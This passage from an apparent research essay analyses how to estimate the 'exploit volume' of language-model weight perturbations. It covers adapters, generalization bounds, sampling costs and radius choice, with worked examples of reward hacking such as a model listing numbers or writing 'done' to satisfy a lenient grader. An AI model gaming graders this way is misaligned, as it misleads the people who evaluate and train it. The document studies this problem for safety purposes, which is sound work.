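Style is a natural candidate for what such small adapters change, because a model can apply the same style to every problem. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested how far a change that is the same for every input can go. Their *shift adapter* adds one learned vector to the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text at a given position, after each layer:

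h′ = h + b

Each layer has its own vector b, which is the same for every input and position. A model with L layers of width d therefore has L × d numbers to train.

The main comparison covered 18 language models and 17 tasks, including commonsense questions, text classification and expert-level multiple choice. The models averaged 62.0% before training, 74.6% with the shift adapter and 74.5% with a rank-8 LoRA. The two adapters differed by at most 1.2 points on any task. Fine-tuning all the weights for the same number of steps gave an average of 71.8%. The training was supervised, so TinyLoRA's poor results with supervised training don't carry over to every small adapter and task.

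Gröger and colleagues also tested which parts of their trained LoRAs improved accuracy. They averaged what each LoRA added to the computation over many inputs. Applying only this average preserved 85% of the improvement, while removing it and keeping only the part that varied with the input preserved 61%. A constant addition is therefore usually enough to get most of the improvement, but the part that varies with the input can also produce much of it.

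Each vector raised accuracy on its own task by about 12 points and left average accuracy on the other 16 tasks almost unchanged. The vectors can also store a limited amount of new information. A shift adapter trained on tables of arbitrary key-value pairs could recall about 200 entries, and the number it recalled eventually fell as the tables grew. It failed to learn to compute the number of words in the input modulo three, doing no better than always giving the most common answer.

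These limits affect which exploits a constant shift could produce. A shift should be able to make the model write lists, since that is the same habit on every problem. But suppose a faulty grader accepted the word "done" whenever the number of words in the problem was divisible by three. A shift could make the model write "done" every time, but probably not only on the problems where the grader accepts it. A count of exploits among sampled shifts would then miss this selective version.

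A shift adapter is about two hundred times smaller than a rank-8 LoRA, but it is still far too large for a grid. On Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers of width 3,584, it has 100,352 parameters. Trying just two values for each would require 2^100,352 models, a number with more than 30,000 digits. One could restrict the vectors to combinations of a few fixed ones, much as TinyLoRA restricts R, but would then have to repeat the comparison with LoRA.

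Shifts may also produce models that full fine-tuning can't reach exactly, and exploit volume among shifts would then describe those models. Thirteen of the 18 models have no bias terms, the weights that add constants, so a shift adds to their architecture instead of changing an existing weight. TinyLoRA doesn't have this problem because it only changes existing weight matrices.

### What a short description guarantees

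A trained TinyLoRA is small enough to limit how much the model can have memorized. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) uses this limit to derive a guarantee about performance on new problems. If someone tries a huge number of models on a fixed set of problems, one of them may score well by chance. But a C-bit description can specify at most 2^C different updates, so when C is small compared with the number of problems, a high score is unlikely to be luck.

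Their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true reward ≥ measured reward − Δ(1 + 1/√n) √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

Here m is the number of training problems, n is the number of answers sampled per problem, and Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. The true reward is the average reward over all problems from the same source as the training problems.

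To keep C small without losing too much accuracy, Zhu and colleagues worked in three stages:

1. They trained a rank-64 LoRA on Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-weight model, by reinforcement learning. This was the teacher.
2. They trained a TinyLoRA student by *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token.
3. They rounded each of the student's 3,984 numbers, 16 for each of 249 matrices, to one of five values.

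The final updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits to describe, depending on the domain. For maths, C was 7,726 and m was 456,285, or one bit for every 59 problems. With 64 answers per problem and δ at 0.05, the formula subtracts about 8.6 points. Zhu and colleagues estimated the reward from a sample of 4,096 problems, which subtracts about 2 more. The penalty for an update of a million 16-bit numbers would be about 390 points on a 100-point scale, so the formula would guarantee nothing.

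Across maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

The guarantee holds for whichever reward is put into the formula, so it applies to exploits as well as to honest solutions. If a small update makes a model list numbers and the lenient grader accepts nearly all of its answers in training, then by the theorem the grader will accept most of its answers to new problems too. Exploits in small adapters are therefore worth taking seriously, since they are unlikely to be accidents of a few training problems. The formula can also be applied to the intended criterion, even if the model was trained on a different reward. But the bound then only limits how far the intended score on new problems can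 fall below the intended score measured on the training problems, so a high proxy reward doesn't guarantee a high intended score.

A short description doesn't imply a large volume. If we generated updates by flipping a fair coin for every bit, the chance of getting one particular 7,726-bit description would be about 1 in 10²³²⁶. Many other settings probably produce the same behaviour, so the chance of getting that behaviour must be higher. We can't work out how much higher from the description length, so we would need sampling or some other estimate of volume.

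### How small to go

Removing numbers from the adapter makes the remaining space easier to sample. An adapter with one 16-bit number has at most 65,536 settings, so an experimenter could test them all. But removing numbers also ties together changes that an exploit might need to make separately. In a 13-number TinyLoRA with 16 matrices to a group, for example, the random changes to all the matrices in a group get stronger or weaker together.

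An adapter that is too small can also distort the exploit share. The share can approach 100% when exploits need fewer dimensions than honest solutions, as the previous section described. An adapter that can express honest solutions but no exploits produces the opposite error, a share of 0% by construction.

Morris and colleagues tested ways to divide a fixed number of trainable values among the matrices of 3-billion-weight models. Reducing u to 1 for every matrix before making matrices share values worked better than sharing first. When sharing was necessary, grouping matrices at similar depths worked better than grouping matrices of the same type. These are sensible defaults, but they come from training for correct maths answers, and the best arrangement for expressing exploits could be different.

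Whether a small adapter is enough also depends on the exploit. List-writing is largely a matter of style and format, and small adapters seem to be good at changing both. If the 13-number results are mostly elicited style, the adapter could still be used for this kind of exploit, but there would be a strong reason not to assume that it covers exploits that require new skills, such as finding a bug in a grading program and writing code to exploit it. Morris and colleagues report TinyLoRA results only on maths. Zhu and colleagues extend the method to programming and database queries, but they use 3,984 numbers.

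Format also complicates the choice of the reward cutoff r. Under a strict grader, a model near the anchor might earn more reward just by putting its answer in the expected form, without exploiting the grader or getting better at maths. A lenient grader already accepts many answers in other forms, so the anchor scores higher. Experimenters should therefore score the anchor with the study's exact prompt and graders and set r from that score, because a baseline taken from another paper could be off by 12 points.

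### Testing the adapter on a known exploit

Before sampling, one can check whether the adapter can express a known exploit, using a procedure suggested by the methods above.

1. **Make a teacher that has the exploit.** For the lenient grader, this can be as simple as the anchor with an added instruction to list every number from 1 to 1,000. Gröger and colleagues used a similar trick, training adapters on a model's own answers under an instruction and then dropping the instruction. For an exploit that no instruction produces, train all the weights or a large LoRA against the flawed grader. Confirm that the teacher passes the reward cutoff r and falls below the intended cutoff c.
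2. **Fit the small adapter to the teacher.** On-policy distillation is a good first choice. In maths, it gave Zhu and colleagues training rewards about 10% higher than direct reinforcement learning with the same kind of adapter. Supervised training on written examples is a weaker test, given how badly it did with 13 numbers on GSM8K.
3. **Grade the result on new problems.** Remove the instruction, and use the same two graders and cutoffs that will later classify the samples. A model that lists numbers on half of the problems may resemble the teacher and still miss the reward cutoff.
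4. **Do the same with an honest teacher.** Otherwise there is no way to tell whether a lopsided exploit share reflects the model's neighbourhood or the limits of the adapter.
5. **Repeat with several draws of the random matrices.** One draw of P₁ to Pᵤ may happen to suit the exploit, especially when u is 1.

A successful fit proves that the adapter can express that exploit for that draw, because the fitted adapter is itself an example. A failed fit is harder to interpret, because the optimizer may have missed a setting that works, as supervised training apparently did on GSM8K. It therefore makes sense to try other learning rates and direct reinforcement learning before rejecting that size. If a larger TinyLoRA then succeeds with the same teacher and training, the small one was probably too restrictive. The experimenter can add trainable parameters until the adapter can fit both the exploit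 and the honest solution.

The check should decide the adapter's size but not its random matrices. Keeping whichever of 20 draws fitted the exploit best would select a subspace for containing exploits, and the count would be too high. Drawing new matrices at the chosen size avoids this. If some of the new draws can't express the exploit, the experimenter should still keep them, because they are part of the average over random subspaces.

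The fitted settings must not guide the choice of subspace, but they are worth saving because their distance from the anchor shows how far the samples have to reach. If every fitted exploit lies five units away and nearly all the samples fall within one unit, we should expect a count of zero, however well the adapter can express the exploit.

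## How many samples it takes to cover a subspace

A 13-number adapter defines a 13-dimensional space of models, and the number of samples needed depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Finding every exploit region above a certain size requires *coverage*, meaning that every point of the space lies within a set distance of a sample. The number of samples this takes rises exponentially with the dimension. Estimating what fraction of the space consists of exploits requires only random draws, and for a given fraction the error doesn't depend on the dimension. A few thousand draws are enough to estimate the fraction for a common exploit in 13 dimensions or in 13 million, but far too few to cover either space.

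### The cost of a grid

The simplest way to cover a space is to try every combination of k evenly spaced values per coordinate. This takes k models for one coordinate, k² for two, and k^d for d.

A published run gives a rough idea of how long this would take. Gan and Isola report that a cluster of 200 Nvidia GH200 processors needed 3.2 minutes to run their random-guessing method with 2,000 altered copies of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights. (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the method's gains but found that it doesn't need weight changes to get them, which makes no difference to the timing.) That is about ten models per second for the cluster, or 19 seconds per model for one processor. At the same rate, grids would take:

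| Dimensions | Points, three values per axis | Time | Points, ten values per axis | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 3 seconds | 1,000 | 96 seconds |
| 6 | 729 | 70 seconds | 10⁶ | 27 hours |
| 8 | 6,561 | 10.5 minutes | 10⁸ | 111 days |
| 13 | 1.6 million | 43 hours | 10¹³ | 30,000 years |
| 120 | 2 × 10⁵⁷ | 5 × 10⁴⁸ years | 10¹²⁰ | 3 × 10¹¹¹ years |
| 200 | 3 × 10⁹⁵ | 8 × 10⁸⁶ years | 10²⁰⁰ | 3 × 10¹⁹¹ years |

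These times are calculated from a single report on a short task, Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. In the study's standard setup, answers could be at most 1,024 tokens long.

The 13- and 120-dimensional rows match two adapters that Morris and colleagues trained on GSM8K, and the 200-dimensional row is close to RoBERTa-Large's intrinsic dimension on MRPC. A thousand times as many processors would cut the time for the fine grid in 13 dimensions to about 30 years. In 120 dimensions, even a grid with two values per axis would need about 10³⁶ models.

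No arrangement of samples avoids the exponential growth. If every point in a ball of radius 1 around the anchor must lie within ε of a sample, then the balls of radius ε around the N samples must cover the large ball. Each small ball has ε^d times the volume of the large one, and their volumes must add up to at least its volume, so N must be at least (1/ε)^d.

There is also an upper limit on the number of samples needed. Add samples one at a time, each more than ε from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. Every point is then within ε of a sample, because otherwise there would be room for another. Balls of radius ε/2 around the samples don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Comparing volumes again gives

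(1/ε)^d ≤ N ≤ (1 + 2/ε)^d

where N is the smallest number of samples that covers the ball. In 13 dimensions with ε at 0.1, N lies between 10¹³ and about 1.5 × 10¹⁷. Conversely, however one places 5,000 samples, some point of the 13-dimensional ball will be at least 0.52 from all of them. A million samples only lower that figure to 0.35.

A grid also fits a ball poorly. Suppose each of 13 coordinates runs from −1 to 1 and takes the values −2/3, 0 and 2/3. Of the 1.6 million combinations, only 339 lie within distance 1 of the centre, because any point with three or more non-zero coordinates falls outside. Nearly all of the 43 hours would go to models in the corners of the cube, which are typically about twice as far from the anchor as the edge of the ball is.

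### Estimating a fraction

For random draws, the calculation is different. Each draw from the reference distribution is an exploit with probability p, the exploit volume. A single yes-or-no outcome has variance p(1 − p), and averaging N independent outcomes divides the variance by N. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimated fraction and the true one, is therefore

√( p(1 − p) / N )

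This formula does not include the dimension. In the hypothetical example from the first section, 150 of 100,000 draws were exploits, so the estimated volume is 0.15%. The standard error is about 0.012 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.13% to 0.17%. At Gan and Isola's rate, 100,000 draws would take 2 hours and 40 minutes.

The exploit share is less precise because it is estimated from the high scorers alone. There were 200 of them, so the estimated share of 75% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If high scorers are rare, the share can remain uncertain even after a large number of draws.

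For a rare exploit, the relative error matters more, and it is about one divided by the square root of the number of exploits found. Reducing the error to 10% of the true value therefore requires finding about 100 exploits. If the exploit volume is 1%, this takes 10,000 draws, or 16 minutes. At one in 10,000, it takes a million draws and 27 hours, and at one in a million, 100 million draws and 111 days.

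The dimension can still affect the number of samples needed, because p can depend on it. In the example from the section on intrinsic dimension, random draws often land in the slab but almost never in the cube, whose volume shrinks tenfold with each added dimension.

The formula also assumes that the draws are independent. Draws from a single random subspace estimate the exploit volume of that subspace but don't show how much the volume varies between subspaces. An experimenter can estimate the average over random subspaces by drawing new random directions for every sample. Drawing a few hundred samples from each of several subspaces is better for measuring how much they differ.

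### When no exploit turns up

If the exploit volume is p, the chance of finding no exploits in N independent draws is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on p of about 3/N, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. For N = 5,000, the number of draws in Gan and Isola's main experiments, the bound is 0.06%, or about one in 1,700. Drawing that many samples would take eight minutes.

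If the true volume were above 0.06%, at least 95% of such experiments would find an exploit. The probability that the volume is below 0.06% also depends on what one believed before sampling, so it need not be 95%. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6/N, or 0.09%.

The bound on the exploit share can be much weaker. Suppose only 40 of the 5,000 models score high, and all 40 pass the intended criterion. The exploit volume is still below 0.06%, but the share could be as high as 7%, because only the 40 high scorers provide evidence about it.

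Errors in the intended criterion loosen the bound too. If the stricter check detects only 80% of exploits, a count of zero supports a bound of 3/(0.8N), or 0.075% for 5,000 draws. If it can't detect a certain kind of exploit, more draws won't reveal that kind.

A small bound also does not imply that training is safe. An optimizer that follows the score can quickly reach a region far too small for 5,000 random draws to hit, as in the ten-dimensional cube.

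### What each model costs

Gan and Isola estimate the computation for random guessing as

operations ≈ 2NDPL

N is the number of sampled models, D the number of problems each one answers, P the number of weights in the model, and L the number of tokens per problem. (In the section on intrinsic dimension, D stood for the number of weights.) The factor of 2 reflects the roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight needed to process a token. There is no term for training because sampling uses only forward passes, the computation a model runs to produce text.

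With 2,000 models, 200 problems, 7 billion weights and 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 5.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. A full fine-tuning run must also compute gradients but doesn't have to repeat the work for thousands of separate models.

Sampling time is proportional to L, so agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps and uses tools, take far longer. If each task takes 51,200 tokens, 50 times the Countdown limit, 5,000 draws would take almost 7 hours instead of 8 minutes, and the coarse 13-dimensional grid would take 89 days instead of 43 hours. These are probably underestimates, because many Countdown answers may have been shorter than the limit, the formula leaves out the part of attention computation that grows with the length of the text, and programs and websites take time to respond. Estimating a common exploit from random draws would still be practical, but most grids would take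 too long.

Using fewer problems per model saves computation but makes each model's score less reliable. If a model is right half the time, its score has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points on 200 problems and 11 on 20. With 20 problems, many models near the reward cutoff would score on the wrong side of it.

Testing in two stages avoids much of this loss. If the cutoff is 80%, one can give every model 20 problems, drop those that solve ten or fewer, and give the rest the remaining 180. A model whose true score is 80% has only about a 0.3% chance of being dropped. If 90% of the models are dropped, the average falls from 200 problems per model to 38. Checking the intended criterion takes even less computation, because only models that pass the reward cutoff need this stricter check, and it can be run on answers they have already generated.

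Small adapters don't automatically make sampling faster. Storing 1.6 million 13-number adapters takes only about 41 megabytes, but each sampled model still has to run in full. Morris and colleagues also had to merge each adapter into the model's weights to generate text, because their inference software didn't support adapters of rank below 4. Software that applied tiny adapters separately could run many sampled models at once using one copy of the frozen weights in memory.

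### What a grid adds

A grid shows both how many exploits there are and where they are. In three dimensions, a grid of 1,000 evenly spaced models shows whether exploits begin next to the anchor or only far from it, and whether honest solutions lie in between. A random sample also records locations, but in a high-dimensional space its points are too sparse to form a map. Gan and Isola mapped random weight changes by projecting them onto two dimensions, which can place models side by side even when they are far apart in the full space.

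Neighbouring grid points can also suggest whether an exploit region is connected. If all the list-writing models form one block, an optimizer could move through it in small steps, whereas separate blocks might correspond to different exploits. But the grid can miss a gap between two adjacent list-writing models, or a thin strip joining two blocks that look separate. Testing extra models along the line between two list-writing models takes little compute and can reveal gaps.

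A grid is also guaranteed to sample every box above a certain size. On a cube with sides of 1 and ten values per axis, the points are 0.1 apart, so any box aligned with the axes and more than 0.1 wide in every direction must contain at least one. In three dimensions, a box just over 0.1 wide in every direction fills about 0.1% of the cube. A thousand random draws would miss it about 37% of the time, and a 95% chance of hitting it would require about 3,000 draws.

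But the guarantee fails for regions thinner than the grid spacing, even if they are large. Suppose the exploits fill a slab 0.09 wide that lies between two layers of grid points and extends across the whole cube. The slab makes up 9% of the space, so about 90 of 1,000 random draws would land in it, but none of the grid points would. Shifting the grid by a random amount removes the bias, but the estimate is still crude. It would be 10% for nine shifts in ten and zero for the rest.

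This weakness gets worse as the dimension rises. A grid with three values per axis in 13 dimensions contains 1.6 million models but tests only three settings of each coordinate, and some points in the cube are 0.6 of a side length from the nearest model. If a behaviour depends mostly on one coordinate, nearly all of those models are repeats. A grid is most useful in about three to six dimensions, for example on a slice through a larger subspace. It works best alongside random draws, which measure the volume.

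### Getting more from each sample

An *adaptive grid* starts coarse and adds points only where they seem useful, such as in cells near an exploit or where neighbouring scores differ sharply. In six dimensions, going from ten to twenty values per axis everywhere would take 64 million models, or 71 days at the earlier rate. Refining only 1% of the cells would take 640,000 models, or 17 hours. The refined cells then have more points per unit volume, so any estimate must weight each point by the volume it represents.

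Skipping a cell is safe only if the score can't change too quickly. Suppose the reward cutoff is 80%, the model at the centre of a cell scores 50%, and the corners are 0.1 away. If the score never changes by more than 300 points per unit of distance, no model in the cell can score above 80%. Nobody knows such a limit for a language model, and a search that skips cells with low-scoring centres would miss any narrow exploit region inside them.

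*Low-discrepancy points*, such as Sobol sequences, spread samples more evenly than random draws without repeating the same few values on each axis. They work best when the quantity being averaged varies smoothly or depends mainly on a few coordinates at a time. The average reward may meet that condition, but an exploit count jumps from 0 to 1 at the cutoffs, and the usual error bound generally doesn't apply when that boundary is slanted or curved. For N samples in d dimensions, the worst-case error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log N)^d / N, which is too large to be useful in 13 dimensions at any realistic N. Low-discrepancy points may still do better than random draws in practice. Repeating the sequence with several independent randomizations gives an unbiased estimate and a way to measure its error.

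A *surrogate model* predicts the scores of models that nobody has run. It is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby settings have similar scores and gives an uncertainty with each prediction. According to a first-order analysis by Dufour and colleagues, small weight changes act mainly by shifting the scores of possible next tokens. These shifts are gradual, which makes the assumption plausible, but a model that always picks the top token can still switch abruptly to a different answer. Averaging over many problems smooths out these jumps unless a single switch, such as starting a list, affects all the problems at once.

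In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) used a Gaussian process surrogate to search a 64-dimensional random subspace around Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. After each evaluation, the surrogate chose the next direction and distance to test. In preliminary results, the best model from 200 of these evaluations matched or beat the best of 1,000 ordinary random draws in most settings. On Countdown with the smallest model, for example, test accuracy was 9.3% with the surrogate and 6.8% with random draws.

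The search was efficient but did not cover the subspace. One run with the largest model found a setting with 34.5% test accuracy, while the ten runs averaged 19.7%. Later runs never found that region again, even in the same subspace. The search also favoured settings that scored well by chance. Among the best candidates in one GSM8K run, accuracy on the 200 problems used for selection rose by another eight points while accuracy on new problems stayed flat. Anyone who searches for exploits this way should therefore retest them on new problems.

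A search guided by a surrogate can prove that an exploit exists, but the fraction of exploits among the points it visits isn't the exploit volume, because it deliberately concentrates on promising areas. To estimate volume, one can train a surrogate to label settings as exploits or not, apply it to millions of random draws without running the models, and correct its errors with N fresh draws that are actually run:

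estimate = fraction labelled as exploits + average of (true label − predicted label)

A label is 1 for an exploit and 0 otherwise. The correction makes the estimate unbiased even if the surrogate's smoothness assumption is wrong, as long as the fresh draws weren't used to fit the surrogate. If 10% of settings are exploits and the surrogate mislabels 1% of all settings, the correction needs about a ninth as many draws as direct counting for the same precision. If the exploit volume is one in a million, the surrogate helps only if it mislabels fewer than one setting in a million. Fitting a surrogate that accurate would require examples of the exploit, which random draws rarely produce.

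## Setting the sampling distribution and its radius

Before drawing any samples, an experimenter has to choose the reference distribution's centre, its coordinates and a typical distance from the centre. The distance is the easiest to get wrong, because the same noise level produces very different distances depending on how many coordinates it is applied to. Noise of 0.005 moves a 7.6-billion-weight model about 436 units if applied to every weight, but only about 0.018 units if applied to 13 adapter coordinates.

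### The anchor

An exploit volume measured around a base model describes the exploits that lie close to the pretrained weights. Around an instruction-tuned model, the volume also reflects whatever the developer's later training made more or less likely. For a forecast of a particular reinforcement learning run, the anchor should be the exact checkpoint from which that run starts, because even a short round of fine-tuning beforehand can change which exploits the model learns, as Lyu and colleagues found.

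The anchor also affects how hard a reward cutoff is to meet. Morris and colleagues list a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 65.5% for an untrained maths version of the same size. With a cutoff of 80%, a sample near the instruct model can pass without changing the anchor's behaviour, whereas a sample near the maths model has to gain about 15 points. Within the first few units of distance, most samples around the instruct model would therefore pass, but hardly any around the maths model would.

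Moving the anchor along a single training run can have just as large an effect. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles using *evolution strategies*. This method scores a few dozen randomly altered copies of the model, then moves the weights by a score-weighted average of the alterations. At several points in each run, they drew 300 random changes and tested them at nine noise levels.

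Around the starting model, increasing the noise hardly changed the average score but spread the scores out, so a good number of samples beat the starting model. After 100 training steps, more noise consistently lowered the score. After 500 steps on Sudoku, samples at a noise level of 0.001 scored several standard deviations below the checkpoint itself. An experimenter who measured solution density only around that checkpoint would conclude that improvements are very rare, although they were common around the starting model.

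### Coordinates that distort volume

Regions of equal volume in the space of trained parameters can cover different volumes of weight changes. This happens in LoRA even when the weight matrix is a single number and the change to it is the product ab of two trained parameters. The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 both give a change of 1. A square with sides of 0.01 centered on (1, 1) covers changes from about 0.99 to 1.01, while the same square centered on (10, 0.1) covers changes from about 0.95 to 1.05. A distribution that gives the two squares equal probability therefore spreads that probability over a range of weight changes about five times as wide for the second square.

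Sampling the factors from a Gaussian doesn't make the changes Gaussian. If a and b are independent standard normal numbers, their product has mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard normal number, but it is more often very small or very large. About 22% of the products lie within 0.1 of zero, compared with 8% for a normal number. About 2% lie more than 3 away from zero, compared with 0.3%. An exploit that required a change larger than 3 would therefore have about seven times as much volume under the product distribution as under the normal one.

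*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) analyses the same construction for full-size matrices. EGGROLL is an evolution strategies method that adds a product of thin random matrices, often a single column times a single row, to each weight matrix. Many altered models can then share one copy of the base weights, which makes sampling much faster. The entries of the product are uncorrelated and have the same variance as ordinary Gaussian noise. However, the possible products fill zero volume in the space of all matrices, and their distribution varies with direction.

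Using rank-one noise instead of dense Gaussian noise makes little difference to training. For a matrix 4,096 wide, it adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance of an update, at least where the reward is locally linear. If the reward is a quadratic function of the weights, the average update is exactly the gradient. But an exploit count is far from quadratic, because it jumps at the cutoffs. A rank-one change also concentrates its whole length in one channel, so at this width its largest effect on any input direction is about 32 times that of a dense Gaussian change of equal length. The two kinds of noise could easily produce different numbers of exploits, so a volume measured with one does not estimate the volume measured with the other.

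LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA avoid the problem because their weight changes are linear in the trained numbers. A linear map that loses no dimensions multiplies every volume by the same factor and turns a Gaussian into another Gaussian. Let M be the matrix whose columns are the weight changes produced by setting one trained number to 1 and the rest to 0. If each trained number in v has standard deviation s, the weight change is

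δ = Mv, with covariance s²MMᵀ

The resulting cloud of samples is usually stretched, because TinyLoRA multiplies its random matrices by the strengths in Σ, and equal noise therefore moves some matrices further than others. To remove the stretch, one needs only a small u × u matrix G = MᵀM, with entries

Gᵢⱼ = sum of tr(PᵢᵀΣ²Pⱼ) over the adapted weight matrices

Drawing v = sG^(−1/2)z, where z is standard normal, gives equal noise in every direction of the subspace. In the 13-number adapter, each number controls its own group of matrices, so G is diagonal. The correction therefore divides each number by the length of the weight change that one unit of that number produces.

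### Noise per coordinate and total distance

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of n perpendicular directions moves a model a typical distance of σ√n. At σ = 0.005, this distance is 436 units for n = 7.6 billion, where √n is about 87,000, and 0.018 units for n = 13, where √n is about 3.6.

At 0.018 units, the sampled models might be almost identical to the anchor. Spread across 7.6 billion weights, the distance is about 0.0000002 per weight. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the values next to 0.02 are about 0.0001 away, so merging the adapter into the weights would round nearly all of the change to zero. Five thousand such samples would contain no exploits because they were all copies of the anchor. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) kept each TinyLoRA setting separate from the base weights, which avoids this rounding.

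The relative spread of distances also differs. Dailey and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the distance approaches σ/√2 in high dimensions, and it is already close to that in 13. At σ = 0.005 it is about 0.0035 units, which is a fifth of the typical distance in 13 dimensions but less than a thousandth of a percent of it in the full model. Full-model noise therefore puts every sample on a thin shell. Scaling all samples to one fixed distance makes for a cleaner comparison between full-model noise and noise in a small subspace.

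### Choosing a radius

The radius could match the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights, but that distance depends greatly on the training method. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in turn. After the first task, Countdown, the two methods they compared had reached similar accuracy, but GRPO had moved the weights 1.00 unit and evolution strategies had moved them 87. After the fourth, the distances were 1.84 and 173.

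Weight changes of equal length may also have different effects. GRPO moves the weights in a direction chosen to raise the reward. A random change of length 1 to a model with 4 billion weights typically has a component of only 0.000016 along that direction. When Hoy and colleagues moved the model gradually along GRPO's update, accuracy rose steeply over a very short distance and fell again soon after they passed the trained model. Full-model noise of the same length as GRPO's update would probably give samples that behave almost exactly like the anchor.

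Length matching works better inside a small adapter, where training and sampling use the same few coordinates. An experimenter can train the adapter on the proxy reward several times and use the median distance travelled as the radius. Adam, the usual optimizer, changes each coordinate by at most roughly the learning rate η per step, so S steps move it at most about ηS. Kulkarni and colleagues used this upper limit instead, searching the box from −ηS to ηS in every coordinate and using a surrogate model to choose which settings to test.

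With up to four trained numbers, this search matched or exceeded GRPO's gains, so the box contains settings about as good as those GRPO finds. It may also contain many that GRPO would never visit, because training steps partly cancel and rarely push every coordinate to its limit at once. In 13 dimensions, the corners of the box, where every coordinate is at its limit, are 3.6 times as far from the anchor as the centres of its faces.

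A second option is to match the change in the model's outputs. The *KL divergence* from the anchor measures this change:

KL = average of [ln p_new(y) − ln p_anchor(y)] over answers y written by the new model

Here p_new(y) and p_anchor(y) are the probabilities that the altered model and the anchor give to the answer y. KL doesn't depend on how one parametrizes the weights, so one can use it to compare full-model noise with a 13-number adapter. For small changes, KL grows with the square of σ, and a few pilot runs are enough to find the σ that gives a chosen average KL. In the Countdown experiment of Hoy and colleagues, the average KL from the starting model was 0.21 for evolution strategies and 0.38 for GRPO, even though evolution strategies moved the weights 87 times as far.

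KL depends on the prompts, however. On chemistry questions, the same two sets of models had KL values of 0.13 and 0.04, which reversed their order. Sets of models with matching KL on the task's own prompts may therefore still differ greatly in KL on other prompts.

A tight KL limit can also exclude the exploits we want to count. If the anchor uses a trick in a fraction q of its answers, any model that uses it in every answer has a KL from the anchor of at least ln(1/q) per answer. In the starting model of Lyu and colleagues, only 19 of 174,760 answers used any of the 14 tricks, so the minimum is about 9.1. Rejecting every sample with a KL above 9 would therefore exclude every model that always uses one of these tricks. The limit's unit matters, because 9.1 per answer is only 0.03 per token if an answer has 300 tokens.

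The third option, sweeping the radius and reporting a curve, requires the fewest assumptions. The exploit volume is zero at the anchor, unless the anchor is itself an exploit, and probably returns to zero once the noise is strong enough to destroy the model's ability to write. A measurement at a single radius could fall anywhere on this curve. Gan and Isola measured solution density only at σ = 0.005, although their random-guessing method mixes several noise levels. Mixing is reasonable for finding good models, but a count pooled over noise levels would not show how exploit volume changes with the radius.

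Taking 5,000 draws at each of seven radii, with each radius double the previous one, would take just under an hour at the rate used in the previous section. Using the same random directions at every radius, as Dailey and colleagues did, also shows how far along each direction a model turns into an exploit. If a study needs one headline figure, the experimenter should choose its radius before seeing the curve, to avoid the temptation to report the peak.

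### One subspace, many subspaces and the full space

A random direction in a randomly drawn subspace is a random direction in the full space. To see why, let Q be a random set of d perpendicular unit vectors in D dimensions, drawn so that every orientation is equally likely, and let z be any unit vector with d entries. The sampled direction is Qz. Rotating the whole space turns Q into another set that was just as likely, so it also turns Qz into a direction that was just as likely. No direction is favoured, and therefore

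average over Q of P(exploit at θ₀ + ρQz) = P(exploit at θ₀ + ρw)

where ρ is the radius, z is a random unit vector in d dimensions and w is one in D dimensions. Averaging over many random subspaces at a fixed radius thus recovers the full-space density on that sphere. To match noise of 0.005 on every weight of a 7.6-billion-weight model, the samples in a 13-dimensional subspace must also lie 436 units from the anchor, which means a typical value of 121 per coordinate instead of 0.005.

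The exploit volume measured in one subspace can be far from the average over subspaces. Suppose there are three weights, and the exploits form a round patch covering 10% of a sphere around the anchor. A random line through the anchor meets the sphere at two opposite points. For 20% of lines, one of these points lies in the patch, so the exploit volume is 50%. It is zero for the other 80%, which makes the average 10%.

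Random subspaces have no advantage if the goal is only to estimate the full-space volume, because the experimenter can draw full-space noise directly. They are useful when the experimenter wants a map or a grid, or wants to study training confined to a subspace.

Averaging over many draws of TinyLoRA's random matrices gives the exploit volume for a fixed subspace, not for the full parameter space. TinyLoRA always takes its input and output directions from the top singular vectors of the weights. With a frozen rank of 2, each of the 196 adapted matrices in Qwen2.5-7B can change in four independent directions, so every draw lies in the same 784-dimensional subspace.

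Matching the two distributions by length would be worse. Full-model noise of 0.005 moves the model 436 units in total but only 0.14 units within those 784 dimensions. A TinyLoRA sample 436 units from the anchor would be about 3,000 times further out along the model's strongest channels, and would very likely write nonsense. Matching KL is a better way to compare the distributions, though they would still cover different sets of models.

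### How many directions matter

Random changes might improve a model so often because only a few directions affect the score much. In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that a small number of high-curvature directions dominate improvement, and that this number doesn't grow in proportion to the model. If the columns of U are those k directions and A is the set of movements along them that raise the score, then

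P(improvement) = P(Uᵀε ∈ A)

where ε is the random change. The remaining directions don't enter the formula, however many billions there are.

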